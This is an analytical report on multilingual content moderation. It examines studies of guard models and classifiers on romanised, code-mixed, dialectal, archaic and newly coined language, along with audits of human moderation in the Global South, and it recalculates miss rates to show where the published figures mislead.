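To build a local model, Chu and colleagues drew on conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and posts from PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. Annotators found 669 harmful prompts. A language model then turned harmless prompts into harmful variants, and annotators approved 633 of these. The researchers trained Llama Guard on 16,267 examples, about 7% of them harmful, using a single graphics processor. They also trained two smaller versions on sets that were about half harmful. These are the results on the same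 test prompts, with counts calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Training examples | Harmful prompts missed (of 133) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 532) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | No local training | 58 | 14 |
| TWGuard | 16,267 | 8 | 1 |
| Half harmful, with variants | 2,336 | 5 | 5 |
| Half harmful, without variants | 1,078 | 3 | 9 |

Local training reduced both false alarms and missed threats, and about a thousand examples were enough for most of the gain. TWGuard's F1 was 0.965, up from 0.676 for Llama Guard. The researchers favoured the version with the fewest false alarms because, in their experience, false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs. That version missed five more prompts than the smallest version, which makes it a poor choice for a service whose main concern is catching threats. The local training does not seem to have weakened the model elsewhere,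 as its F1 on ToxicChat was 0.645, compared with a published 0.538 for Llama Guard.

The gains could be smaller in real use. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training examples, and variants of one original prompt could appear in both. The study also had no matching prompts in another region's Mandarin. Llama Guard does not officially support Mandarin, so some of its misses may reflect poor handling of Mandarin in general.

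To save work, the researchers used Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service to select prompts for annotation, and took their harmless examples from those that scored low. Harmful slang that neither service recognised could therefore have entered the training data as harmless. The test would then have marked a classifier correct for not flagging it.

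## What happens when languages and scripts are mixed?

Many people in South and Southeast Asia use two or more languages in one message, and many type languages such as Urdu and Bangla in Latin letters. A classifier may have been trained on plenty of text in English and in Urdu script, but romanised Urdu with a few English words resembles neither. Romanised spelling also varies from writer to writer, so even a common word appears in several forms, some of them rare.

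"Main tujhe meeting ke baad dekh lunga" is a mild threat in romanised Urdu with one English word. Word for word it means "I'll see you after the meeting", but people say it to mean "I'll deal with you after the meeting".

### Following one sentence through a system

A system with a separate classifier or translator for each language must first identify the language, and many language identifiers assign one language to the whole message. The Latin letters and the word "meeting" suggest English, as does "main", which means "I" here but looks like the English adjective. If the identifier labels the message English, an English classifier receives five words it may never have seen, and if it labels the message Urdu, the message may go to a classifier trained only on Urdu script.

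The tokenizer then splits the message into pieces. It might cut "lunga", part of the verb, into "lung" and "a", while the spelling "loonga" would produce different pieces. As with "skelp", the problem is probably that the model has seen this sequence of pieces too rarely. The tokenizer probably doesn't lack suitable pieces. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, ran 5,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages through two multilingual tokenizers, and both could represent all of the text. Those prompts were in native scripts, but Latin letters are even less likely to be missing.

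Finally, the classifier has to recognise the threat. If it learned the idiom in Urdu script, it must also have learned that "dekh lunga" is the same expression in Latin letters. Otherwise it may rely on the most familiar word, "meeting", and give the message a low score. Translating the message first may not help, because the literal translation sounds friendly.

### Changing only the written form

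To find out whether mixing or romanisation does more damage, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, tested the same 2,049 Bangla prompts in three forms. One was in Bangla script and one in Latin letters. For the third, software replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The 1,351 unsafe prompts ranged from insults to requests for seriously harmful help. These are the miss rates:

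| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Six language models told to classify (average) | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |

Mixing made little difference, but romanisation roughly doubled the miss rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard. Llama Guard 3's miss rate was slightly lower for text in Latin letters, though it was above 50% in every form. The effect of romanisation also varied widely among the six language models. Command A+'s miss rate rose from 49.2% to 87.8%, while Gemma 4's rose only from 47.4% to 49.1%, so romanised text need not be much harder for a model than native script.

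Software produced both altered versions, and nobody checked them. Swapping individual words ignores the grammar that people follow when they switch languages, so natural mixing could be easier or harder than this test suggests. Software may also spell romanised words more consistently than people do, which would make the test too easy.

The researchers then trained a small classifier on one form at a time and tested it on all three. The table gives the F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over four levels of severity.

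| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed | Tested on romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The classifier could apply little of what it learned in one script to the other, even though the words and their order were the same and the underlying model had already learned from pairs of texts in native script and Latin letters. Training the classifier on all three forms fixed this, and it then worked well on each.

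The full classifier missed no more than 1% of unsafe prompts in any form, but it would probably miss more in real use. For 576 of the 698 harmless test prompts, the researchers used templates to turn product reviews into customer complaints. A classifier could do well by recognising complaints and flagging everything else. Ordinary conversation about crime, illness or politics would be a much harder test.

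Studies of harmful requests to chatbots also tend to find weaker safeguards in languages with less training data, as Kabir and colleagues note.

### Urdu in two scripts

An August 2026 study of Urdu seems to point the other way. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked five chat models to label 4,396 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The posts came from three datasets in Nastaliq, the usual style of Urdu script, one in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters), and one that mixed Roman Urdu with English. Each model labelled each post, translated it into English and then labelled its own translation.

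| Model | Label changed in translation | Harmful in English, normal in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The last column, which the researchers call the "missed-in-Urdu" rate, is a share of all posts, including harmless ones, so it is not a miss rate in the usual sense. It also uses the model's label for its own translation as the standard, so it excludes harm that the model misses in both versions.

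Judging by the human labels, the problem may be larger. All five models labelled 1,216 posts "normal" that the original annotators had labelled hateful. Nobody has reviewed these posts, so some of the human labels may be wrong. The one post that the researchers describe defends a religious minority, so its "hateful" label looks like an annotator's mistake.

A minority of the label changes were misses in Urdu. For GPT-4o, those misses account for 2.4 of the 18.0 percentage points. In the remaining cases, the label switched between "hateful" and "offensive", or the model flagged the original and passed the translation. Changes from harmful in the original to normal in English were more common with the Llama and Qwen models, so translation hid some harm as well as revealing it.

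Translation quality also affected the results. On a subset of 125 posts, three models changed their labels for 12.0% to 15.2% of posts after Google Translate translated them, and for 19.2% to 24.8% after a weaker open system did.

Every model changed its labels least often on the Roman Urdu and mixed posts. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest this is because Roman Urdu shares more words and word pieces with English than Nastaliq does. But each script was tested on different posts, whereas the Bangla study used the same prompts throughout. The mixed dataset also came from research on emotion, so it may contain little abuse, and a model that labels nearly every post normal will look consistent.

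The Bangla study is therefore better evidence about the effect of script, despite its artificial text. Many models also score poorly on Roman Urdu in absolute terms. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), Mistral-7B, a small model, reached an F1 of only 0.56 on Roman Urdu hate speech when given no examples and 0.67 when given a few.

Models are inconsistent between languages even when the prompts are written formally. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave ten chat models 500 prompts in each of 12 languages. Translators had instructions to use a formal or neutral style unless the context demanded otherwise, so the prompts do not test informal or mixed text. GPT-4o judged each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to all 12 versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time.

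That figure sounds worse than it is, because one different label in 12 is enough to break the agreement. If each version had an independent 84.26% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match about 12.8% of the time (0.8426¹²). GPT-4o's judgements also agreed only moderately with human ones (κ = 0.64), so judging errors probably caused some of the differences.

### RabakBench: thirteen systems and Singlish

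Singlish speakers routinely mix English with words from Malay, Hokkien, Tamil and other languages. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a test set called RabakBench from 1,341 Singlish examples and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *Rabak* is Singlish for "extreme".

Some of the examples were comments from Singaporean web forums, and others were comments that the researchers had reworded as requests to a chatbot. Language models wrote the remaining 293, which the researchers kept because an existing classifier had misjudged them. A human reviewer removed any that made no sense or did not fit local usage.

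Six Singlish speakers labelled 50 examples, and the researchers used these labels to choose language models to label the full set. For each speaker in turn, they checked whether a model agreed with the other five at least as well as that speaker did. The three best models then labelled all 1,341 examples by majority vote. Each model's agreement with the human consensus was between 0.68 and 0.72 (Cohen's kappa). 76.6% of the examples counted as unsafe because they contained hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm or other misconduct.

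Language professionals agreed on 20 example translations in each language. GPT-4o mini then translated the full set, guided by these examples and instructed to keep the rudeness of the original. Each translation kept the label of its Singlish source.

Chua and colleagues tested 13 systems. These are the F1 scores of eight of them, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
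|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| DuoGuard | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
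| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

The other five averaged 69.5 (Google Cloud Model Armor), 66.2 (Azure AI Content Safety), 51.6 (PolyGuard), 51.1 (OpenAI's moderation service) and 31.7 (ShieldGemma).

Chua and colleagues conclude that existing systems handle local language poorly, so they miss local harms and flag harmless local speech. Their main example of over-flagging is "jump down MRT track", an exaggeration that refers to Singapore's metro. They report that people recognise it as a common expression of frustration, while most of the systems flag it as self-harm.

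### Would flagging everything score higher?

A system that flagged every example in RabakBench would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 76.6%. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.766 × 1 ÷ (0.766 + 1) = 0.867

or 86.7 on the scale of the table, which is higher than every score there. A useless system would therefore have come first. F1 ignores the harmless examples that a system correctly leaves alone, so it says little about over-flagging when most of the test set is harmful.

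Low scores are still informative, because with so many harmful examples a system can get one only by missing a lot of harm. With 23.4 harmless examples for every 76.6 harmful ones, the definition of F1 gives

recall = F1 × (1 + 0.305 × false-positive rate) ÷ (2 − F1)

Because the false-positive rate must lie between 0 and 1, each score limits the possible range of recall. Llama Guard 3's score of 54.8 in Singlish means it missed between 51% and 62% of the unsafe examples. Qwen3Guard's score of 79.0 means it missed between 15% and 35%. Both models missed a substantial share of the unsafe examples, but the scores alone can't show which of the leading systems is best.

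The choice of examples also put some systems at a disadvantage. The researchers selected the 293 model-written examples using the mistakes of five classifiers, four of which were among the 13 in the final test: OpenAI's moderation service, AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Azure AI Content Safety and Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard did not have this disadvantage. gpt-oss-safeguard also had an advantage because it received RabakBench's own definitions of harm as its policy. For most of the other systems, the researchers had to match different sets of categories to those definitions.

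The Tamil scores are weak evidence about slang. AWS Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5 in Singlish but less than 1 in both Chinese and Tamil, which suggests that the service hardly worked in those two languages. A vast amount of Chinese text is online, so a general shortage of data can't explain the low Chinese score. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard did better in Tamil than in Singlish.

The Tamil machine translations were also poor. Human raters gave them an average of 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.83 for Chinese and 4.09 for Malay. If a translation lost the insult in the original, it would still carry the original's "unsafe" label, and the test would penalise a system for correctly passing it. The translations also don't show how Tamil speakers in Singapore would write the same messages.

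The Singlish results are the best evidence about mixed language, but they have no matching baseline in standard English. Chua and colleagues compare WildGuard's average of 47.3 with the 86.1 it achieved on standard English benchmarks, but most of that drop comes from Malay and Tamil, and WildGuard scored 78.9 on Singlish. The two tests also use different examples and definitions of harm, so even the remaining gap of 7.2 points may not be due to Singlish. Testing WildGuard on standard English versions of the same 1,341 examples would show how much of the gap is.

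Finally, some of the labels conflict with the paper's conclusions. The instructions to the labelling models gave a student's remark about failing exams and jumping "down MRT track" as an example of suicidal thoughts. If the models followed that example, RabakBench would count as correct the same kind of flag that the paper criticises. The same instructions classed swearing about a long queue as misconduct, so a system that allowed the complaint would appear to have missed harm. Many operators would want to allow it, so the disagreement is about policy rather than a failure to understand Singlish.

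### Hate speech in Singlish and casual language

A second test suggests that Singlish is not unusually difficult for language models. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on short hateful and harmless statements in Singlish and seven Southeast Asian languages. The models' average F1 was 73.8 in Singlish, behind only Vietnamese (77.6) and Indonesian (74.2). Tagalog (66.7) and Tamil (69.1) were the hardest. The translators preferred to keep each statement mostly in one language, and the researchers left deliberately mixed cases, such as Tagalog with English, for future work. The Tagalog result is therefore weak evidence of how well models handle the mix of Tagalog and English that people in Manila often write.

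The researchers also had a language model write a more casual set of statements. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, scored 79.4 on these in Singlish and 74.8 in Tagalog, down from 83.1 and 82.6 on the first set. Casual language may be harder, but the casual statements were also less reliable. When native speakers checked 100 in each language, 86% of the Singlish statements met the quality standard, compared with 61% of the Tagalog ones.

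Ng and colleagues then trained nine of the models on existing hate speech datasets. On the first set of Singlish statements, seven of the nine improved, and Gemma's F1 rose from 74.5 to 86.2. On the casual statements, the trained models caught more hate but also flagged more harmless slang. The "Singlish" training data may partly explain this, because it consisted of two general English datasets that probably contain very little harmless Singlish.

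## Do outdated and newly coined words escape detection?

An old word may be rare in a classifier's training data because few people still use it, and a new word may be missing because people coined it after training ended. Other words gain a second meaning, such as "gammon", which refers to a cut of ham but also became a political insult in Britain. A classifier trained only on the food sense will miss the insult, while one trained mostly on the insult may wrongly flag recipes that use the word.

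Classifiers trained on older posts often miss more abuse in newer posts, but new topics and names seem to explain much of the difference. The evidence on individual new words is weak, and there is even less evidence on outdated words.

### Old names for household hazards

In a constructed example, a grandmother breaks an old thermometer and writes to a chatbot, "The quicksilver went all over the carpet and the baby was crawling in it." Quicksilver is an old name for mercury, which is poisonous. In another, a user writes that her husband has mistakenly swallowed "wood alcohol", an old name for methanol. Both users need prompt advice from a poison centre.

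A system that doesn't recognize "quicksilver" may treat the first message as a question about cleaning carpets. "Wood alcohol" could be more dangerous because, like the Scots "greeting", it looks familiar, so a system may treat it as ordinary alcohol and underestimate the risk. Developers can link either name to the modern one, as with "nosebleed" and "epistaxis", but only if they think of the old name.

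No published study appears to have tested guard models on any archaic wording, so the miss rate for messages like these is unknown. The training data of large language models probably includes many uses of "quicksilver", since old books are free online. *Chronoberg* (Hegde, Paul and colleagues, 2025), for example, collects 25,061 English books published between 1750 and 2000 from Project Gutenberg, a free digital library. But the word may not appear in the training data of a simple classifier trained only on recent social media posts.

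The closest evidence comes from insults in 16th-century English. Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Across Time*, found that prompted language models classified Early Modern English invective more accurately than modern hate speech, even though the language was less familiar. They attribute this to clearer labels in the historical collection, so the result doesn't mean that old wording is easy to classify. Smaller models trained for the task did better than the prompted models. In *The InviTE Corpus* (2025), which covers religious disputes in Tudor England, the most successful models had also learned from historical text, which suggests that familiarity with the language helps. Neither study covers people today who use a single old word in an otherwise modern message.

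### Training on older posts and testing on newer ones

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, measured how much performance classifiers lose over time. They split each of five datasets of dated social media posts in two ways. In the chronological split, they trained classifiers on the oldest 70% of posts and tested them on the newest 15%. In the random split, they drew the training and test posts from the whole period. The table gives results for the best classifier in each language, calculated from the published recall figures.

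| Posts | Period | Miss rate, random split | Miss rate, newest posts | False-positive rate, random split | False-positive rate, newest posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | April 2013 to January 2016 | 16% | 53–60% | 8% | 3% |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days in 2017 | 16% | 16–23% | 2% | 2% |
| Italian tweets, hate against immigrants, Muslims and Roma | February 2015 to April 2017 | 50% | 69% | 5% | 5% |
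| Spanish tweets, hate speech | February to December 2017 | 45% | 58% | 10% | 3% |
| Chinese Weibo comments, sexism | April 2012 to June 2020 | 36% | 25% | 11% | 19% |

Two of the miss rates are ranges because the study's separate figures for abusive tweets don't quite match its averages.

The English classifier for sexism and racism missed more than half of the abuse in the newest tweets, but it also raised fewer false alarms. The Spanish classifier changed in the same way. Both had become less likely to flag any text, so a lower threshold might recover some of the missed abuse. The Italian classifier missed more hate without raising fewer false alarms, so it had become worse at telling hate from harmless text. Time alone does not determine how much a classifier loses. The Chinese dataset covers the longest period, yet its classifier missed less in the newest comments and flagged more harmless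 ones.

Much of the loss in the first dataset came from tweets about an Australian cooking show. The dataset's makers had used the show's name as a search term, and many of the newest abusive tweets attacked female contestants. The annotators knew the show and had labelled such attacks sexist, but the classifier had been trained on few tweets about these women. It missed one in which a viewer wanted to slap a contestant called Kat with a spatula, though it tended to catch similar tweets that also contained a word like "girls".

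"Kat" is a name, not slang, and the vocabulary as a whole hardly changed. About 22% of the distinct words in the test tweets did not occur in the training tweets in the random split, compared with 27% in the chronological split. A few unfamiliar names can evidently make detection much worse if they appear in a large share of the abuse.

Jin and colleagues then removed words tied to particular topics and trained the classifier again. The gap in average F1 between the two splits shrank from 12.9 to 9.7 points (on a scale of 0 to 100), but only because both scores fell and the score on the random split fell further. F1 on the newest tweets dropped from 74.7 to 72.1.

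They also tested OpenAssistant, a general language model, without training it on any of the tweets. Its F1 on the sexism and racism data was 7.2 points higher for the newest tweets than for the random selection, perhaps because more of the newest ones contained swearing. So the trained classifiers had trouble with the newest tweets because they had learned from older ones, not because the newest tweets were harder in themselves.

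How recent the training data is seems to matter more than how much there is. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work on Italian tweets about immigrants, in which adding training data from closer to the test period greatly improved results, but just adding more data did not. All these classifiers are now old, and a guard model would recognise many more names and topics.

### Do language models miss more hate as time passes?

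In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, including two commercial moderation services, on English-language Reddit posts from Singapore dated 2017 to 2022. Most models' F1 on hateful posts fell over that period, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and fail to recognise newer ones.

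The published scores point to a simpler explanation. When hate becomes rarer, precision falls and pulls F1 down, even if the error rates stay the same. One small model in the study never correctly identified a hateful post, apparently because it labelled everything harmless. The F1 of such a model on harmless posts is

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

where p is the share of posts that are harmless. Its score was 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, which gives a p of about 0.50 and 0.71. Hateful posts therefore fell from about half of the sample to 29%.

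Together with a model's F1 on hateful and on harmless posts, these shares give estimates of its recall and false-positive rate:

| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 and 2022 | Estimated recall, 2017 and 2022 | Estimated false-positive rate, 2017 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.60 | 81%, 81% | 31%, 36% |
| Perspective API | 0.49, 0.44 | 35%, 34% | 8%, 8% |
| mT0-large | 0.50, 0.38 | 49%, 49% | 44%, 44% |

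None of the three classifiers missed a noticeably larger share of hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017. Their F1 scores fell mainly because hateful posts became rarer, although GPT-4o also raised somewhat more false alarms.

The test still does not show whether new words escape detection. Every model with a known cutoff was trained on data up to at least September 2021, so most of the posts were no newer than the models' training data. A proper test would use posts written after a model's training ended and report the miss rate for each year.

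### Adding one new word to a sentence

The same researchers also isolated the effect of new words using 341 pairs of Reddit sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaces one word with a term that emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling", while keeping the meaning.

Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective API in 2.9%. Models changed their labels most often for words built from parts of existing ones, such as "doomscrolling". OpenAI's moderation service gave every sentence the same label, so it never changed one.

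A label can change in either direction, so these figures are not miss rates. Few of the sentences can have been hateful. If the moderation service passed them all, its score means that about 94% were harmless and roughly 20 were hateful. GPT-4o changed its label in 32 pairs, so at least a third of those pairs must then have been harmless. The researchers also didn't replace the same words with ordinary synonyms, so some labels might have changed after any substitution. The design is close to ideal for finding a vocabulary blind spot, but it would need several hundred hateful pairs and a comparison set with familiar synonyms.

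Young people's slang changes especially fast. Hegde and colleagues cite work showing that rapid change can make models less reliable, including a 2025 evaluation by Mehta and Giunchiglia of safety systems on the language of Generation Alpha (children born since about 2010). A fixed list of such slang would soon be out of date.

### Familiar words with a second meaning

A word that gains an insulting sense often keeps its harmless one. "Snowflake" can still mean a flake of snow, and "curry" can still mean a dish. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, set out to list such words in English. They began with 21,263 entries from nine collections of offensive terms. Of these, 2,503 had both a derogatory and a neutral sense in Wiktionary and were neither too rare nor too common in two large archives. One archive contains American newspapers from 1770 to 1964, and the other contains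 online posts from 2001 to 2024.

Language models and a manual check then reduced the list to 19 words whose derogatory sense was clearly newer. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their choices, so the list probably misses many such words. All 19 had changed from neutral to derogatory. That is partly a result of the sources, because old newspapers seldom printed insults while the modern archive includes extremist forums. Franzese and colleagues propose the list as a test for moderation systems but did not test any on it.

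Old books provide some evidence that classifiers wrongly apply modern senses to words. Hegde and colleagues ran Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and an open hate speech model on sentences from their collection. All three flagged "Black should never be worn at a wedding", which is advice about clothes. They also flagged an early 20th-century threat to drop someone from a gold expedition if he "got gay", which then meant being cheeky. An older person who still uses a word in its earlier sense could be wrongly flagged in the same way.

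How often this happens is unclear, because nobody labelled the sentences by hand. The researchers instead estimated how positive or negative each word was in each half-century, using the words that appeared in similar contexts. They then scored each sentence from its verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In the earliest periods, 59% of the sentences the open model flagged had a positive score. The researchers count these as contradictions, although a hateful sentence can also use cheerful words. The figure was still 50% in the later periods, so most of the disagreement has little to do with the age of the text.

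Updating a model on recent text can make it worse at handling older usage. Hegde and colleagues trained a small language model on books from successive half-centuries, up to 2000, and then went back and tested it on text from 1750 to 1799. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next word, had risen by 13% on sentences whose words had kept their emotional tone and by 34% on sentences with words whose tone had changed. Developers who retrain a classifier on new slang should therefore check that it still handles older meanings.

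### Outdated terms in museum catalogues

Some outdated words are offensive in themselves, and museums and archives have thousands of catalogue entries that contain them. Whether such a word is a problem often depends on context. "Oriental" is an ordinary description of a rug, but it is outdated and often offensive when applied to a person. It may also be part of a painting's original title, which a museum has good reason to keep.

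The European DE-BIAS project built a tool that finds these terms and explains their history instead of deleting them. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2025) describes the tool's vocabulary of 687 terms in five languages, compiled with members of the affected communities. About a quarter of the terms, such as "Oriental", are ambiguous. The tool's precision was 0.70 when it matched words alone and 0.86 after a language model checked the context. The project did not measure recall, so these figures don't show whether the check also discarded correct flags, or how many harmful terms the tool missed because they weren't in the vocabulary.

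The speaker matters too. An older man who writes that he has been "a cripple since the war" is describing himself and may be asking for help. A classifier could block him if it flags every use of the word, but it would miss the word's use as a taunt if it ignored it altogether.

Deleting old terms from a system's vocabulary would make searching harder for people who still use them. *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used* (2023) found many such terms among the alternative names in Wikidata, a free database, and in the Art & Architecture Thesaurus, which museums use for cataloguing. They may be there so that someone who searches with an outdated word still reaches the right entry. A harm classifier also needs to link old words to current ones, with a note that the old word can offend. The definitions and examples in English and Dutch wordnets, which are dictionaries designed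 for software, often contain contentious terms without such a note.

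## What have audits of working moderation systems found?

On a working platform, a classifier is part of a larger system in which moderators review some of what it flags, managers decide which moderators see which posts, and users report what the software missed. Researchers can feed test messages into a guard model, but outsiders can rarely do this with a working platform, so they mostly rely on interviews, surveys, focus groups and company documents. This evidence has exposed serious language problems, above all the routine assignment of posts to moderators who don't know the dialect, but it doesn't show what share of harmful posts the system misses.

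### What outsiders can see

Interviews with moderators and company staff can show how a company organises the work. Surveys show how many respondents have had a post removed or a report ignored. Focus groups reveal experiences that users share, though participants may influence one another. Company documents give official rules and sometimes staff numbers, but the company chooses what to publish.

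Calculating a miss rate requires a count of all harmful posts, including those that nobody flagged. In a constructed example, people post 1,000 threats in a dialect. Classifiers flag 300 of them and users report another 100. Moderators review these 400 and remove 300. The moderators made the right decision three-quarters of the time, but the system missed 70% of the threats, mostly because 600 never reached a moderator. A user who saw one of those 600 couldn't tell whether classifiers had missed it or a moderator had allowed it. Estimating how many threats went unflagged would take a random sample of all posts, which outsiders usually can't draw.

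### Four languages in ten countries

The most detailed outside evidence comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit that studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the Arabic dialects of north-west Africa), Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua (a group of Indigenous South American languages). *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the four cases.

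| Language | Countries | Users surveyed | People interviewed | Users who had content removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 14 | 41.4% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 23 | 22.4% |
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 17 | 57.8% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 15 | 42.2% |

The Quechua sample sizes are calculated from the totals for all four languages. The interviewees included moderators, company policy staff, digital rights advocates and people who post for a large audience. For Maghrebi Arabic, the researchers also held five focus groups with about 25 users, but later switched to individual interviews to get more detailed accounts.

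Local partner organisations distributed the surveys to frequent social media users, who received $10 for taking part. The samples were not random, so differences between the languages may partly reflect who answered. The percentages also count people rather than posts, so a Quechua speaker who had content removed may have written it in Spanish.

Kiswahili speakers reported the fewest removals, which could mean that platforms make few mistakes in Kiswahili or that they check little of it. About three-quarters of the same respondents were worried about hate speech.

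### Moderators who don't know the dialect

Elswah and colleagues found that Meta, X and YouTube generally apply the same rules everywhere, while TikTok adapts some of its rules to local norms. For example, TikTok allowed Kenyan but not Tanzanian videos of khat, a plant people chew as a stimulant. But local rules don't guarantee that the moderator understands the post.

For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024), Elswah interviewed six current and former Arabic moderators. Moderators for both Meta and TikTok said differences between dialects often confused them. Companies gave them posts from any Arab country, assuming that every Arabic speaker understands every dialect. But the word *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia, and insults and threats vary in the same way.

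One moderator blamed most of the errors on poor understanding of the language. This is only one person's impression, but the working conditions make it plausible. Companies tested new moderators' knowledge of dialects only after hiring and training them, and moderators described the test as easy. A TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day and had between 20 seconds and a minute for each, which left little time to look up a word or ask a colleague. Low pay and distressing material also drove experienced moderators to leave.

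These mistakes can also affect how later posts are classified, because companies use moderators' decisions to train classifiers. Keleg and colleagues found that annotators disagree more about strongly dialectal Arabic, which suggests that such posts may be labelled inconsistently in the training data. Researchers also told Elswah that companies hired annotators who did not speak Maghrebi dialects.

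The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024) draws on accounts from 14 current and former moderators who worked for contractors in Nairobi. The contractors hired Kenyans almost exclusively to review posts from across East Africa. The Kiswahili word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator could mistake a friendly Tanzanian greeting for a remark about someone's sexuality.

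A former moderator said that when a Tanzanian post was unclear, the moderator would ask the quality analyst, who was also Kenyan. The analyst would say to make a decision and discuss it later in training. If the decision turned out to be wrong, the moderator's score fell. This casts doubt on the contractors' own accuracy figures, because if the moderator and the analyst misread a Tanzanian word in the same way, the decision will be recorded as correct.

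### Reviewing a translation

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (2025) reports that some platforms showed moderators only automatic English translations of Tamil posts, without telling them the original language. A large US platform that employed Tamil speakers did not always give them Tamil posts. Staff said that distributing posts regardless of language kept decisions consistent around the world. A former policy lead at one US company said that language coverage mostly came up during a crisis, such as violence linked to posts on the platform.

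If the translation turns a threat into something friendly, a careful human reviewer will miss it just as a classifier would. Machine translation could still be better than giving the post to someone who can't read it, but the interviews don't compare the two.

One company also translated some Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Former Quechua moderators, who worked from policies in Spanish, recalled leaving up harmful posts they understood because the terms had no Spanish equivalents and no rule clearly applied. These moderators had little power to change the policy, even if they knew the language better than anyone else in the company. Lay health terms pose a similar problem when they have no matching concept in the professional vocabulary.

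JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, has moderators from each country review that country's posts. Software removes only spam, insults and posts that several users have reported, and a moderator then checks the reported posts. Digital rights advocates praised the results, but the researchers had no error rates to compare with those of other platforms. With about three million users, JamiiForums is also far smaller than Facebook or TikTok.

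### What users said about errors

Users complained about both missed harm and wrongful removals. A Tamil journalist reported death threats written in Tamil, but the platforms found no violation. When the journalist posted screenshots of the abuse, the platforms removed the screenshots. In North Africa, people who post for a large audience noticed that Instagram immediately hid comments containing "Allahu Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which Arabic speakers use in prayer and to express joy. A researcher at a social media company told Elswah that this could happen because nobody involved in training the model knew the phrase's everyday use.

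The best-known interviewees may have dealt with a different moderation system from ordinary users. TikTok moderators said that only humans review posts from accounts with very large followings, typically in the hundreds of thousands.

Reporting a post often had no effect. About three-quarters of the Tamil respondents had reported something, and 63% of those said the report did not help and the post stayed up. Among Kiswahili speakers who had reported a post, 46% said the platform took action.

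Some of the reported posts may have broken no rule, so these are not miss rates either. Tamil speakers said that platforms left up abuse about caste, an inherited social rank that still matters in much of South Asia, because policies written in the United States did not mention it. If they are right about the cause, a system could recognise every caste insult and still allow them all. Other interviewees complained that well-known insults stayed up even though they appeared to break existing rules. The cause could be a vocabulary blind spot, weak enforcement or both.

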